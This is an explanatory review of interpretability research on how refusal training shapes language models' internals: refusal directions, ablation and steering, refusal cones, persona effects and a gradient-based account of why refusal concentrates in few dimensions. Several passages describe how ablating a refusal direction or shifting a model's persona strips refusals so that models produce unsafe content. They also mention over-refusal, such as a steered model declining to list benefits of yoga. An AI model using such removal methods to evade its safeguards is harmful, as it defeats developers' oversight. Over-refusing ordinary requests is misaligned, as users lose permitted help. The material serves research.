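# Refusal training and its effects on the internal circuits of language models

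## Refusal training and how a model's internals are examined

Refusal training is any fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help stalking someone. It follows pre-training, in which developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pre-training produces a base model. Developers then post-train the base model on examples of how an assistant should answer, including refusals, to produce an instruct model.

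Two models can refuse the same requests and still differ inside, and the difference may only affect their behavior later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two copies of one model, one trained on web pages at the very end of pre-training and the other on safety-related material. Both then went through the same post-training. After the first stage, the safety copy did not refuse consistently more often than the web copy. After the second, it had lost less of its refusal behavior than the web copy on three benchmarks of harmful requests, which refusal counts from the first stage would not have predicted.

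Researchers have looked for side effects of refusal training in a model's answers to harmless requests, its reports about its own internal states, its willingness to ascribe a mind to anything, and its knowledge and reasoning.

### How a model learns to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers. An invented SFT pair might join the request "How do I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" to the target answer "I can't help you read someone's private messages. If something between you is worrying you, I can help you work out how to raise it." Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this quantity:

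loss = −Σ log P(next token of the target answer | the request and the answer so far)

Refusal training uses the same loss for refusals as for ordinary answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the training set as ordinary instruction data plus toxic prompts paired with refusals. It cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. This means the model has generalised well beyond the refusal examples, but the loss does not specify where that generalisation should stop.

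Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. In an invented DPO pair, the request is "Write a letter that looks as if my neighbour's bank sent it", the chosen answer is "I won't write a letter that pretends to come from a bank", and the rejected answer is the letter. Write P for a probability under the model in training and P₀ for the same probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. Then

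loss = −log σ( β · [ log( P(chosen) / P₀(chosen) ) − log( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that scales the comparison. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The loss can fall because the rejected answer has become less likely, even if the chosen one has become no better.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a West African language. Adding DPO cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt, but raters' scores put 94–95% of those refusals in the lowest quality band. With SFT alone, 32% to 45% of answers to harmful prompts had reached medium or high quality. The paper interprets this as SFT teaching the model how to refuse and DPO teaching it when to refuse.

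The wording of the refusals also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources for the chosen answer in a small language model's safety pairs: refusals written by people, and refusals that the SFT model itself produced under a suitable instruction. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and caused what the report calls catastrophic forgetting, a broad loss of earlier abilities. The self-generated refusals taught the model to decline unsafe requests without either problem. Some side effects of refusal training may therefore come mainly from training on unfamiliar text rather than from learning to refuse.

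### Why its own effect is hard to isolate

Developers usually include refusal training in broader training stages rather than running it as a separate step. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released model family, lists 2,152,112 prompts for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of its instruct model, of which 110,295, about 5%, are safety prompts. For direct preference optimization (DPO), it lists 259,922 prompts, of which 26,671, about 10%, are safety prompts. The rest cover mathematics, code, chat, tool use and other tasks. The reinforcement learning stage that follows has no separate safety category in its prompt list.

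Some safety prompts do not call for a refusal. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, has three safety collections that Olmo 3 also draws on. They include harmless prompts so that the model learns to answer them. *Tulu 3* also includes requests that the model should decline for reasons other than harm. These are incomplete requests, requests it has no means to fulfil, and "humanizing" requests, which treat it as a person. This last category complicates any claim about side effects, because if an instruct model denies having feelings, its developers may have trained that denial directly.

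Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore confounds the effects of refusal training with those of the rest of post-training. Those other effects can be broad. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lose across post-training stages and found losses well beyond factual knowledge. The largest losses were in robustness and default behaviour.

A cleaner experiment is to repeat the training without the safety data, which *Tulu 3* did at the SFT stage for a model with 8 billion parameters. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while general knowledge (MMLU) went from 62.1 to 62.0, school mathematics (GSM8K) from 76.2 to 76.9 and coding (HumanEval) from 86.2 to 84.5. The report concludes that safety data is largely orthogonal to the rest. But the experiment scored only the models' outputs and did not examine their internals. The model trained without safety data also still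 scored 74.7 on safety, so some of its safe behaviour must have come from the base model or from the other examples.

In *Olmo 3*, however, adding safety data to a small instruction mix lowered the coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and the score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to 56.0. Safety data probably made up a far larger share of the mix in this test, since the procedure added up to 100,000 examples to a base of 100,000. Adding instruction-following data instead lowered the coding score almost as much, to 14.6, so the coding drop is hard to attribute to refusals in particular.

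Preference training rewards an answer with a single number. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number can combine helpfulness, safety, tone and anything that correlates with them in the data. The optimum of the training objective makes all of these properties more likely, including those nobody meant to reward. When the researchers trained a model on Olmo 3's preference data, its safeguards became weaker than they had been after SFT, although about a tenth of the prompts in that data concern safety.

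### Inside the network

Each of these experiments compares outputs. To examine what produces those outputs, researchers need names for the network's parts and for what they compute.

A transformer language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the activation and adds something to it, producing a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

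Every layer contains two kinds of block. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the position where the answer is about to start can receive information about the request. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) then transforms the activation at each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps as

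x̃ = x + Attention(x and the activations at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property or behaviour varies, such as how formal a text is. A feature is an interpretable unit of activity, often one direction that becomes active when something recognisable is present, such as a French word or a threat. A circuit is a set of causally connected components that together carry out a computation. A very simple circuit would be an attention block that carries a signal that the request is dangerous to the last position, together with an MLP block that turns this signal into the opening of a refusal.

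Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share directions, which is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. They then inspect which texts activate each entry. A variant called a crosscoder learns one dictionary jointly for two models.

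A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input through a small number of active features, which lets researchers follow a circuit through the block. Both tools are approximations, and the analysis omits whatever they fail to reconstruct.

A linear probe is simpler. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to predict a label such as whether the input was harmful. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

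### Finding a direction and testing what it does

To find a candidate direction for refusal, researchers collect activations on harmful and on harmless requests and compare the averages. Let a be the average activation on harmful requests and b the average on harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector and its version of length 1 are

r = a − b

u = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. To see whether the direction has any causal influence, they intervene on an activation x while the model runs. Steering adds the vector, and directional ablation removes the component of x that lies along it:

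steering: x′ = x + r

directional ablation: x′ = x − (u · x) u

The dot product u · x measures how far x extends along u. Arditi and colleagues used both operations to show that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations average (3, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 4) on harmless ones. The difference r is then (2, 0), and the unit vector u is (1, 0). Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), the harmful average. The dot product of (3, 4) with u is 3, so ablating the direction from (3, 4) subtracts 3 · (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

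In this example, ablation changes the harmful activation to (0, 4), a value typical of neither harmful nor harmless requests. The harmless average is (1, 4), and ablation would change that to (0, 4) too. Ablation also affects other features. Suppose the model reads some unrelated property along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5 before ablation and 3.2 afterwards. In general, if another direction has cosine ρ with the ablated one (ρ is 0.6 here, and 0 would mean a right angle), only the fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length remains. If another function changes after ablation, refusal may have been interfering with it, or the two may merely overlap, so experimenters need controls to tell these apart.

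The averages give a different candidate direction at each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. A direction chosen this way will tend to look specific to refusal.

### Destroyed, blocked or moved

Suppose a base model can tell sarcastic insults from sincere ones, but the instruct model trained from it no longer labels them. Training may have destroyed the capacity. If so, the instruct model's activations no longer differ between the two kinds of insult, so no probe can separate them and no intervention on those activations restores the correct labels.

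Training may also suppress the model's ability to recognize sarcasm, leaving it intact but blocking it from the output. In that case, a probe on the activations still distinguishes sarcastic from sincere text, and some intervention, perhaps ablating the refusal direction, restores correct labels.

Refusal training may instead have moved the representation. Sarcasm may now lie along another direction, or the old direction may have taken on another role. A probe fitted to the base model would then give wrong results on the instruct model, while a new probe fitted to the instruct model would work. Steering with the same vector would also have different effects, such as making the base model answer "sarcastic" and the instruct model apologise.

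A feature that training has blocked from a model's output can look as if it has been destroyed. *Hidden not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examines this difference in a network small enough to check completely, an autoencoder that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to keep its output for one feature, B, close to zero. They then measured the probability that an input containing B gets a higher B output than an input without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the compression step frozen, suppression brought this probability to 0.505 in 100 models in which B shared an axis with another feature. Restoring a single bias in the output step to its earlier value raised it to 0.815, which showed that B had been hidden behind a threshold.

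Another attempted repair replaced the clipped output with its absolute value. This raised the B output, but the score fell to 0.159 because the output was now larger on inputs without B. Likewise, in research on refusal, if a model produces more text about a subject after an intervention, that is evidence of an unblocked capacity only if the text is accurate. Experiments therefore have to include cases where the right answer is "no".

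When the compression step could also change during training, B seemed to vanish. Restoring the bias did nothing, and a linear probe scored 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722 and dropped to chance only when the experimenters added a little noise. So a failed probe does not prove that something was destroyed. In practice, "destroyed" means that no readout tried so far has recovered it.

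Another result suggests how training could cause a side effect that nobody intended. Samanta and colleagues applied a loss only to the toy network's 15 other outputs, not to B's own, and B's contribution to the compressed code still shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. It shrank because B interfered with the other outputs, and training reduced that interference. When they set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. The toy network's features are statistically independent, unlike most concepts in language, and it is unknown whether anything similar happens in a language model.

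A natural way to test whether training has moved a representation is to take a probe or direction found in one model and apply it to the other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for true and false statements on a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and applied them to its SFT and instruct versions. On six datasets, the accuracy of these probes was within four percentage points of that of probes fitted on the later models themselves, so the representation of truth had hardly moved. The refusal direction did not transfer as well.

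Du and colleagues also patched activations across models, copying the activation for a true statement from one model into the other's processing of a false one to see whether the answer would flip. Patches from the base model to the post-trained model almost always worked, but patches in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and adds new ones. A failed patch alone does not show whether the post-trained model holds new content or the old content in a format that the base model cannot use. Training a fresh probe on each model would help to decide between these explanations.

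## How refusal is represented in a trained model

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through supervised fine-tuning. To compute each model's direction, the researchers used 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used another 32 of each kind to choose among the candidate directions. They excluded candidates from close to the model's output, because ablating those might stop refusals merely by keeping the model from writing "I", a typical first word of a refusal.

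One experiment tested whether refusal needs this direction by ablating it while the models responded to 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Refusal rates fell, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the answers. A second experiment tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

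Ablation changed little else. In the largest model of each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA has questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a chat model often comes close to refusing.

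These tests show that the direction controls refusal, but not that it is the only direction that does, or what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their contrast sets could not distinguish these possibilities because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so an average over such requests mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

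### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They studied three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token of the user's request and again just before the answer, after the fixed formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

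At each position they computed the average activation p on harmful requests that the model refused and the average q on harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activation x for each mistaken case:

s(x) = cos(x, p) − cos(x, q)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive score means that x lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the answer, they instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. This happened in all three models, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal became strong only in the later layers.

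Much of the refusal signal seems to form while the model processes the formatting tokens. Removing these tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the difference in means at each position. Steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone do not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. When the request is "how to kill the lights in my room?", a model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

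The result for the harmfulness direction is more informative than the result for the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the model's answer towards "yes, this could cause harm", and since the same direction produces refusals elsewhere, it cannot just be a general push towards agreement. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The model might have represented the request as more harmful and still answered "No" because the steering favoured negative openings.

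A model can recognise harm without refusing, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of what it recognises. Zhao and colleagues found that further fine-tuning to accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' internal representation of harmfulness, and a detector built on that representation still worked.

Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the formatting tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues find a representation of refusal rather than of harmfulness. Gemma's warning about yoga may therefore have been the usual wording of a refusal, without any change in how the model represented yoga's harmfulness.

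### Cones of refusal directions

Separating harm from refusal doesn't settle whether refusal itself takes up only one dimension. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) defined what a refusal direction must do, then searched for every direction that does it. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged. Their search optimises a direction for these properties, whereas the difference-in-means method subtracts the model's average activations on one set of prompts from those on another.

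They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Such a region takes the form of a cone:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other and have length 1. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains mixes of both vectors, such as (0.6, 0.8), but not (1, −1), which would strengthen refusal along one vector and weaken it along the other.

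Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. As the number of dimensions increased, more of these directions worked badly, and performance fell faster in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, extra dimensions stopped helping after four. The researchers suggest that larger models can support more dimensions because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model they compared and 1,536 in the smallest).

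A cone of refusal directions is not by itself evidence of several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation extends far enough along one vector w. Adding any direction with a positive component along w will then produce refusals if the addition is large enough, and many directions at right angles to each other can have such a component. Ablation is a stricter test, because removing a direction that only partly aligns with w removes only part of the signal. Even so, the directions in a cone could be different ways of influencing the same process.

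Right angles do not guarantee independence either. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point in the network:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

But the later layers compute from the altered activation, so they may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with the difference-in-means direction and another refusal direction at right angles to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

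They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, x₋ᵥ the activation at the same layer when the model runs with v ablated, and x₋ᵣ the activation when it runs with r ablated. The directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

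Two directions are independent if ablating one does not change how strongly the model expresses the other. The researchers searched for nearly independent directions that still controlled refusal and found several. Each was less effective than the last, but all were much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together reduced refusal more than ablating one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not reduce it further. This is the best evidence so far that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

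The evidence is limited because all the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced using the difference-in-means direction. Other refusal directions may lie outside the cones. A search can also find directions that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that input text could change the activity along one of their independent directions, but they optimised the text for that purpose, and ordinary requests may not have the same effect.

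Ablating a refusal direction can also lower a model's TruthfulQA score. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction. So a good part of the drop that researchers had measured came from using an imprecise direction that overlapped with something other than refusal. A drop of 1.8 to 4.4 points remained even with the optimised direction, which was chosen to spare harmless answers.

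### Eleven kinds of refusal

The work described so far concerns refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories of requests, including several that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, in three instruct models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, while directions from different categories typically had similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain the differences between categories.

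The table gives two of the measurements Joad and colleagues made on Gemma. The middle column compares each direction with the one for general safety requests, which is the closest of the eleven to the direction Arditi and colleagues found. For the last column, they steered Gemma along each direction on 25 prompts that it already refused, and had another language model classify the reason Gemma gave for refusing.

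| Requests used to find the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Most common reason when steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General safety | 1.00 | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | Harm or ethics (72%) |
| Safety concerns, from another dataset | 0.66 | Harm or ethics (56%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | Harm or ethics (100%) |
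| Prompts from a test of over-refusal | 0.63 | Harm or ethics (60%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Too ambiguous to answer | 0.31 | Inability (92%) |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | Inability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | Unclear request (76%) |

The directions fall into two groups. Seven concern safety or policy and resemble one another. For example, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The other four concern requests that are unclear, impossible to fulfil or treat the model as a person. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions vary less than harmfulness directions across kinds of risk, though they compared only harmful requests, all of which would belong to the safety group.

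Some of the distance between the groups probably reflects topic. A request to transcribe a recording differs from a request for help with fraud in many ways besides the reason for declining it, and a difference in means includes all of them. Joad and colleagues describe the over-refusal category as harmless prompts that were wrongly refused, but their appendix puts the test's unsafe prompts on the refused side of the comparison. When they instead contrasted refused harmless prompts with answered ones, the resulting direction was nearly at right angles to the main refusal direction.

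The directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, despite their different angles. The researchers steered each model along each direction on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the highest steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in the other two models, but the direction for incomplete requests was an exception. In Qwen, it left the refusal rates close to their starting level of about half.

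Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. But the high steering strength makes the directions look more alike than they are, because the model refuses almost everything whichever direction is used. At an intermediate strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction, and between 91% and 99% of harmful ones. The directions therefore differ in how much refusal a given amount of steering produces. It is harder to tell whether any direction offers a better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, because refusal of harmful prompts was already close to 100%.

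The steered models also differed in how they refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI without feelings. Gemma showed this pattern most clearly. Llama gave safety reasons when steered along nine of the eleven directions, so the kind of refusal does not always match the direction.

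### How different directions can have the same effect

An invented example with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses when the first coordinate is large. The second coordinate makes it explain that the request is harmful, and the third makes it explain that it is unable to help. Refusals of dangerous requests lie along d₁ = (1, 1, 0) and refusals of impossible requests along d₂ = (1, 0, 1). The cosine between them is

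cos(d₁, d₂) = 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

This is a typical value for two of the categories in Gemma. Steering with either vector raises the first coordinate by 1, so the model refuses equally often with both but gives a different reason for refusing.

Ablation works less evenly. Removing d₁ from a refusal of a dangerous request, (1, 1, 0), leaves (0, 0, 0), but removing it from a refusal of an impossible request, (1, 0, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the refusal signal. Ablating the sum of the two directions, (2, 1, 1), removes the refusal signal from both, leaving (0, 0.5, −0.5) for the dangerous request and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for the impossible one.

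Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When they ablated a direction derived from safety requests, Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech and for help with crimes. It still declined 45% of the requests that treated it as a person and 34% of the incomplete ones, all of which it had declined before. A direction from a mixture of all eleven categories removed more refusals than a direction from any single category. On average over five samples, ablating the mixed direction turned 46% of Gemma's refusals into answers, compared with at most 14% for a single category. (The main text gives 81% for the mixed direction, but the appendix lists that figure for a direction built in another way.)

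One of their results does not fit the example. Two directions for Gemma came from the same safety dataset but from prompts selected in different ways. Ablating one removed 2% of the refusals, and ablating the other removed 76%. A direction can therefore look like a good estimate of refusal, and even make a model refuse when added, but have almost no effect when ablated. If an ablation changes nothing, the direction may have been poorly estimated.

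To look for the shared component itself, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each category they compared how often a feature was active on correctly refused requests and on correctly answered harmless ones:

difference = (share of refused requests with the feature active) − (share of answered requests with the feature active)

They ranked the features by this difference and averaged the directions of the top ten. The resulting vector made Gemma and Llama refuse much as the original directions had, while randomly chosen features had a far weaker effect. A weighted sum of the top features also closely approximated each category's original direction, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97.

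The researchers then compared each category's top 1,000 features from a dictionary of 16,384. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these features, depending on the pair and the layer. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a core of shared features and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few categories. They report that the core contains 878 to 893 features common to all eleven categories, but this cannot be right, because some pairs share fewer than 800.

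The categories may also have less of their refusal mechanism in common than the overlap suggests. Most of them were compared against the same harmless prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts affects all of their lists. Most features of a sparse dictionary are also inactive at any given position. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between refused and answered requests, the rest of each list is filled with features that show no difference. The steering test with ten features does not depend on these long lists and is better evidence that some features can drive refusal.

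It is less clear what the features respond to. Joad and colleagues used a language model to label each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. Some shared features received labels about harmful content and disinformation, while another responded to questions about the model's own bodily history and preferences. Features specific to certain categories concerned, for example, harassment or requests to transcribe audio. The labels also changed with the dataset. One shared feature appeared to concern public-harm messages in the combined dataset and unsupported media formats in a narrower one. It may represent something more general, such as a task the assistant should not take on.

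### Dependence on the assistant's character

A model can contain a refusal signal and still not refuse. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that refusal also depends on how the model represents the assistant's character in its later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting this representation towards a compliant character lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%. Removing the compliant component brought the rate back to 97%, while removing a random direction left it at 2%. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 69% to 32%.

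The compliant direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. Their cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas it would be close to −1 if one were the reverse of the other. Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by strengthening the refusal signal, which failed in earlier layers and partly succeeded in later ones. They infer that the model still computes the signal to refuse but does not express it.

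In Llama, many of the lost refusals did not become real compliance, because 56% of the outputs under the compliant character were incoherent or leaked only parts of an answer. Zhong and Li tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and did not identify the circuit through which character affects refusal.

Refusal also varies with the assistant's character under ordinary prompting. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) measured how often models refuse when a prompt assigns them a persona, and found that the persona significantly affected refusal rates for almost all models and datasets. Across seven models, the average refusal rate was 9.0% for the persona "Black person" and 4.3% for "white person". The study did not examine activations, so it cannot confirm the mechanism that Zhong and Li propose.

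### Dimensions and side effects

The number of dimensions needed to describe refusal depends on what one wants to explain. One direction is often enough to turn refusal up or down, as Arditi and colleagues showed in models with up to 72 billion parameters. More than one is needed to account for the difference between recognising harm and refusing, the several directions that can each reduce refusal independently, and the refusals that remain after researchers ablate a safety direction. The evidence for these additional dimensions comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. No experiment has established an exact number. The largest cones of refusal directions found have five dimensions, but that figure partly reflects the search method and the size of the models.

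The side effects of refusal training depend mostly on the component that many kinds of refusal share. Strengthening this component can make all of these kinds of refusal more likely, even if the training examples covered only one. Requests that merely resemble the refused ones may also activate it, and so may questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Refusals of different kinds of requests partly share a representation, which complicates experiments that remove refusal. Ablating a safety direction derived from requests about harm also eliminated more than half of Gemma's refusals of requests that treat it as a person. If a model begins to describe feelings after such an ablation, it may be reporting an internal state that refusal training had suppressed, or it may only have stopped declining such questions.

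## How training produces the refusal direction

Developers train models to refuse requests as different as fraud, stalking and hate speech, yet a single direction is often enough to control all of these refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the wording of the refusals used in training. They often begin with the same token, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". Training on that token pushes the model's activations in much the same direction whatever the request, so the changes concentrate in a few dimensions.

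As Labunets recounts, Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that the largest updates from safety fine-tuning fall on the first tokens of the answer, and that spreading the updates more evenly made refusal harder to undo by further fine-tuning. The early tokens likely get the largest updates in part because the later tokens of a refusal need little training. Even a base model can predict roughly how a sentence beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't" will go on.

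### From a repeated token to a shared direction

Let h be the activation after the last layer, at the position where the answer is about to start. The model has a vector wₖ for every token k in its vocabulary. The dot product of wₖ and h, plus a constant, gives that token's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the target refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is

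loss = −log pᵣ

The gradient of this loss with respect to h is the direction in which a small change to h would raise the loss fastest:

g = −wᵣ + Σ pₖwₖ

Training lowers the loss by pushing h along −g, towards the vector for the refusal's first token and away from the average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently predicts.

The vector wᵣ is the same for every refusal that opens with r, while the average depends on how the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose, in an invented example, that the vectors for "I", "Sure" and "Here" are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). On one harmful request the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. On another it gives "I" 0.1 and "Here" 0.9. If both target refusals begin with "I", the two pushes are

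(2, 0) − 0.1 · (2, 0) − 0.9 · (0, 1) = (1.8, −0.9)

(2, 0) − 0.1 · (2, 0) − 0.9 · (0, −1) = (1.8, 0.9)

They agree in the first coordinate and cancel in the second, so their average is (1.8, 0).

Training cannot move activations directly. It changes the weights, and the activations change as a result. For one small step of size η on a single example,

change in h ≈ −η J Jᵀ g

where the matrix J describes how h responds to each weight. The repeated token gives the gradients a common part, but the network as it stands before the step determines how that push translates into a change of activation. Features that the model already has can therefore affect where the refusal direction ends up.

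### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix M and computes its stable rank:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries. The denominator is the squared spectral norm, the largest sum of squares that the rows have along any single direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and k if they spread equally over k perpendicular directions. In the example, the squared entries of the two pushes sum to 8.1, of which 6.48 lies along the first coordinate, so the stable rank is 8.1/6.48 = 1.25.

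A lemma in the paper gives the stable rank of the training targets. Let E be a matrix with one row for each of N refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Rows for the same token are identical, and rows for different tokens are at right angles. The squares therefore sum to N, and the most that lies along one direction is the count of the most common first token, c_max. If f_max is that token's share of the refusals, then

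sr(E) = N / c_max = 1 / f_max

If 60 refusals all start with the same token, the stable rank is 60/60 = 1. If 30 start with one token, 20 with another and 10 with a third, it is 60/30 = 2. If three tokens start 20 refusals each, it is 60/20 = 3. The stable rank depends only on how many of the 60 refusals start with the most common token, so it is still 2 if 30 start with "I" and the other 30 each start with a different token.

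The lemma is exact for the targets but does not cover the activations. The gradient also depends on the model's own predictions, which is why the two pushes had a stable rank of 1.25 although both refusals began with "I". The gradient then passes back through the layers, each of which can stretch some directions more than others. Labunets proves that a layer can raise or lower the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the layer stretches any vector. The proof assumes that a layer transforms the gradients for all requests by the same matrix, which is not true of a real transformer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether varied openings lead to varied activations.

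### Tests on a small model

Labunets ran these measurements on OLMo-2 1B, a small openly released model, starting with the finished instruct version. Each measurement used 60 harmful requests. Labunets computed how one small training step on the first token of a refusal would change the activations, then compared these changes with the refusal activations (the activation on each harmful request minus the average on harmless requests). The average of the refusal activations is the difference-in-means vector.

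Training steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. This effect was clear at a middle layer but only partial at the last layer, even though the formula for g applies directly there. The stable ranks of the training changes and the refusal activations were similar, at about 1 to 3, although the maximum possible with 60 requests was 60.

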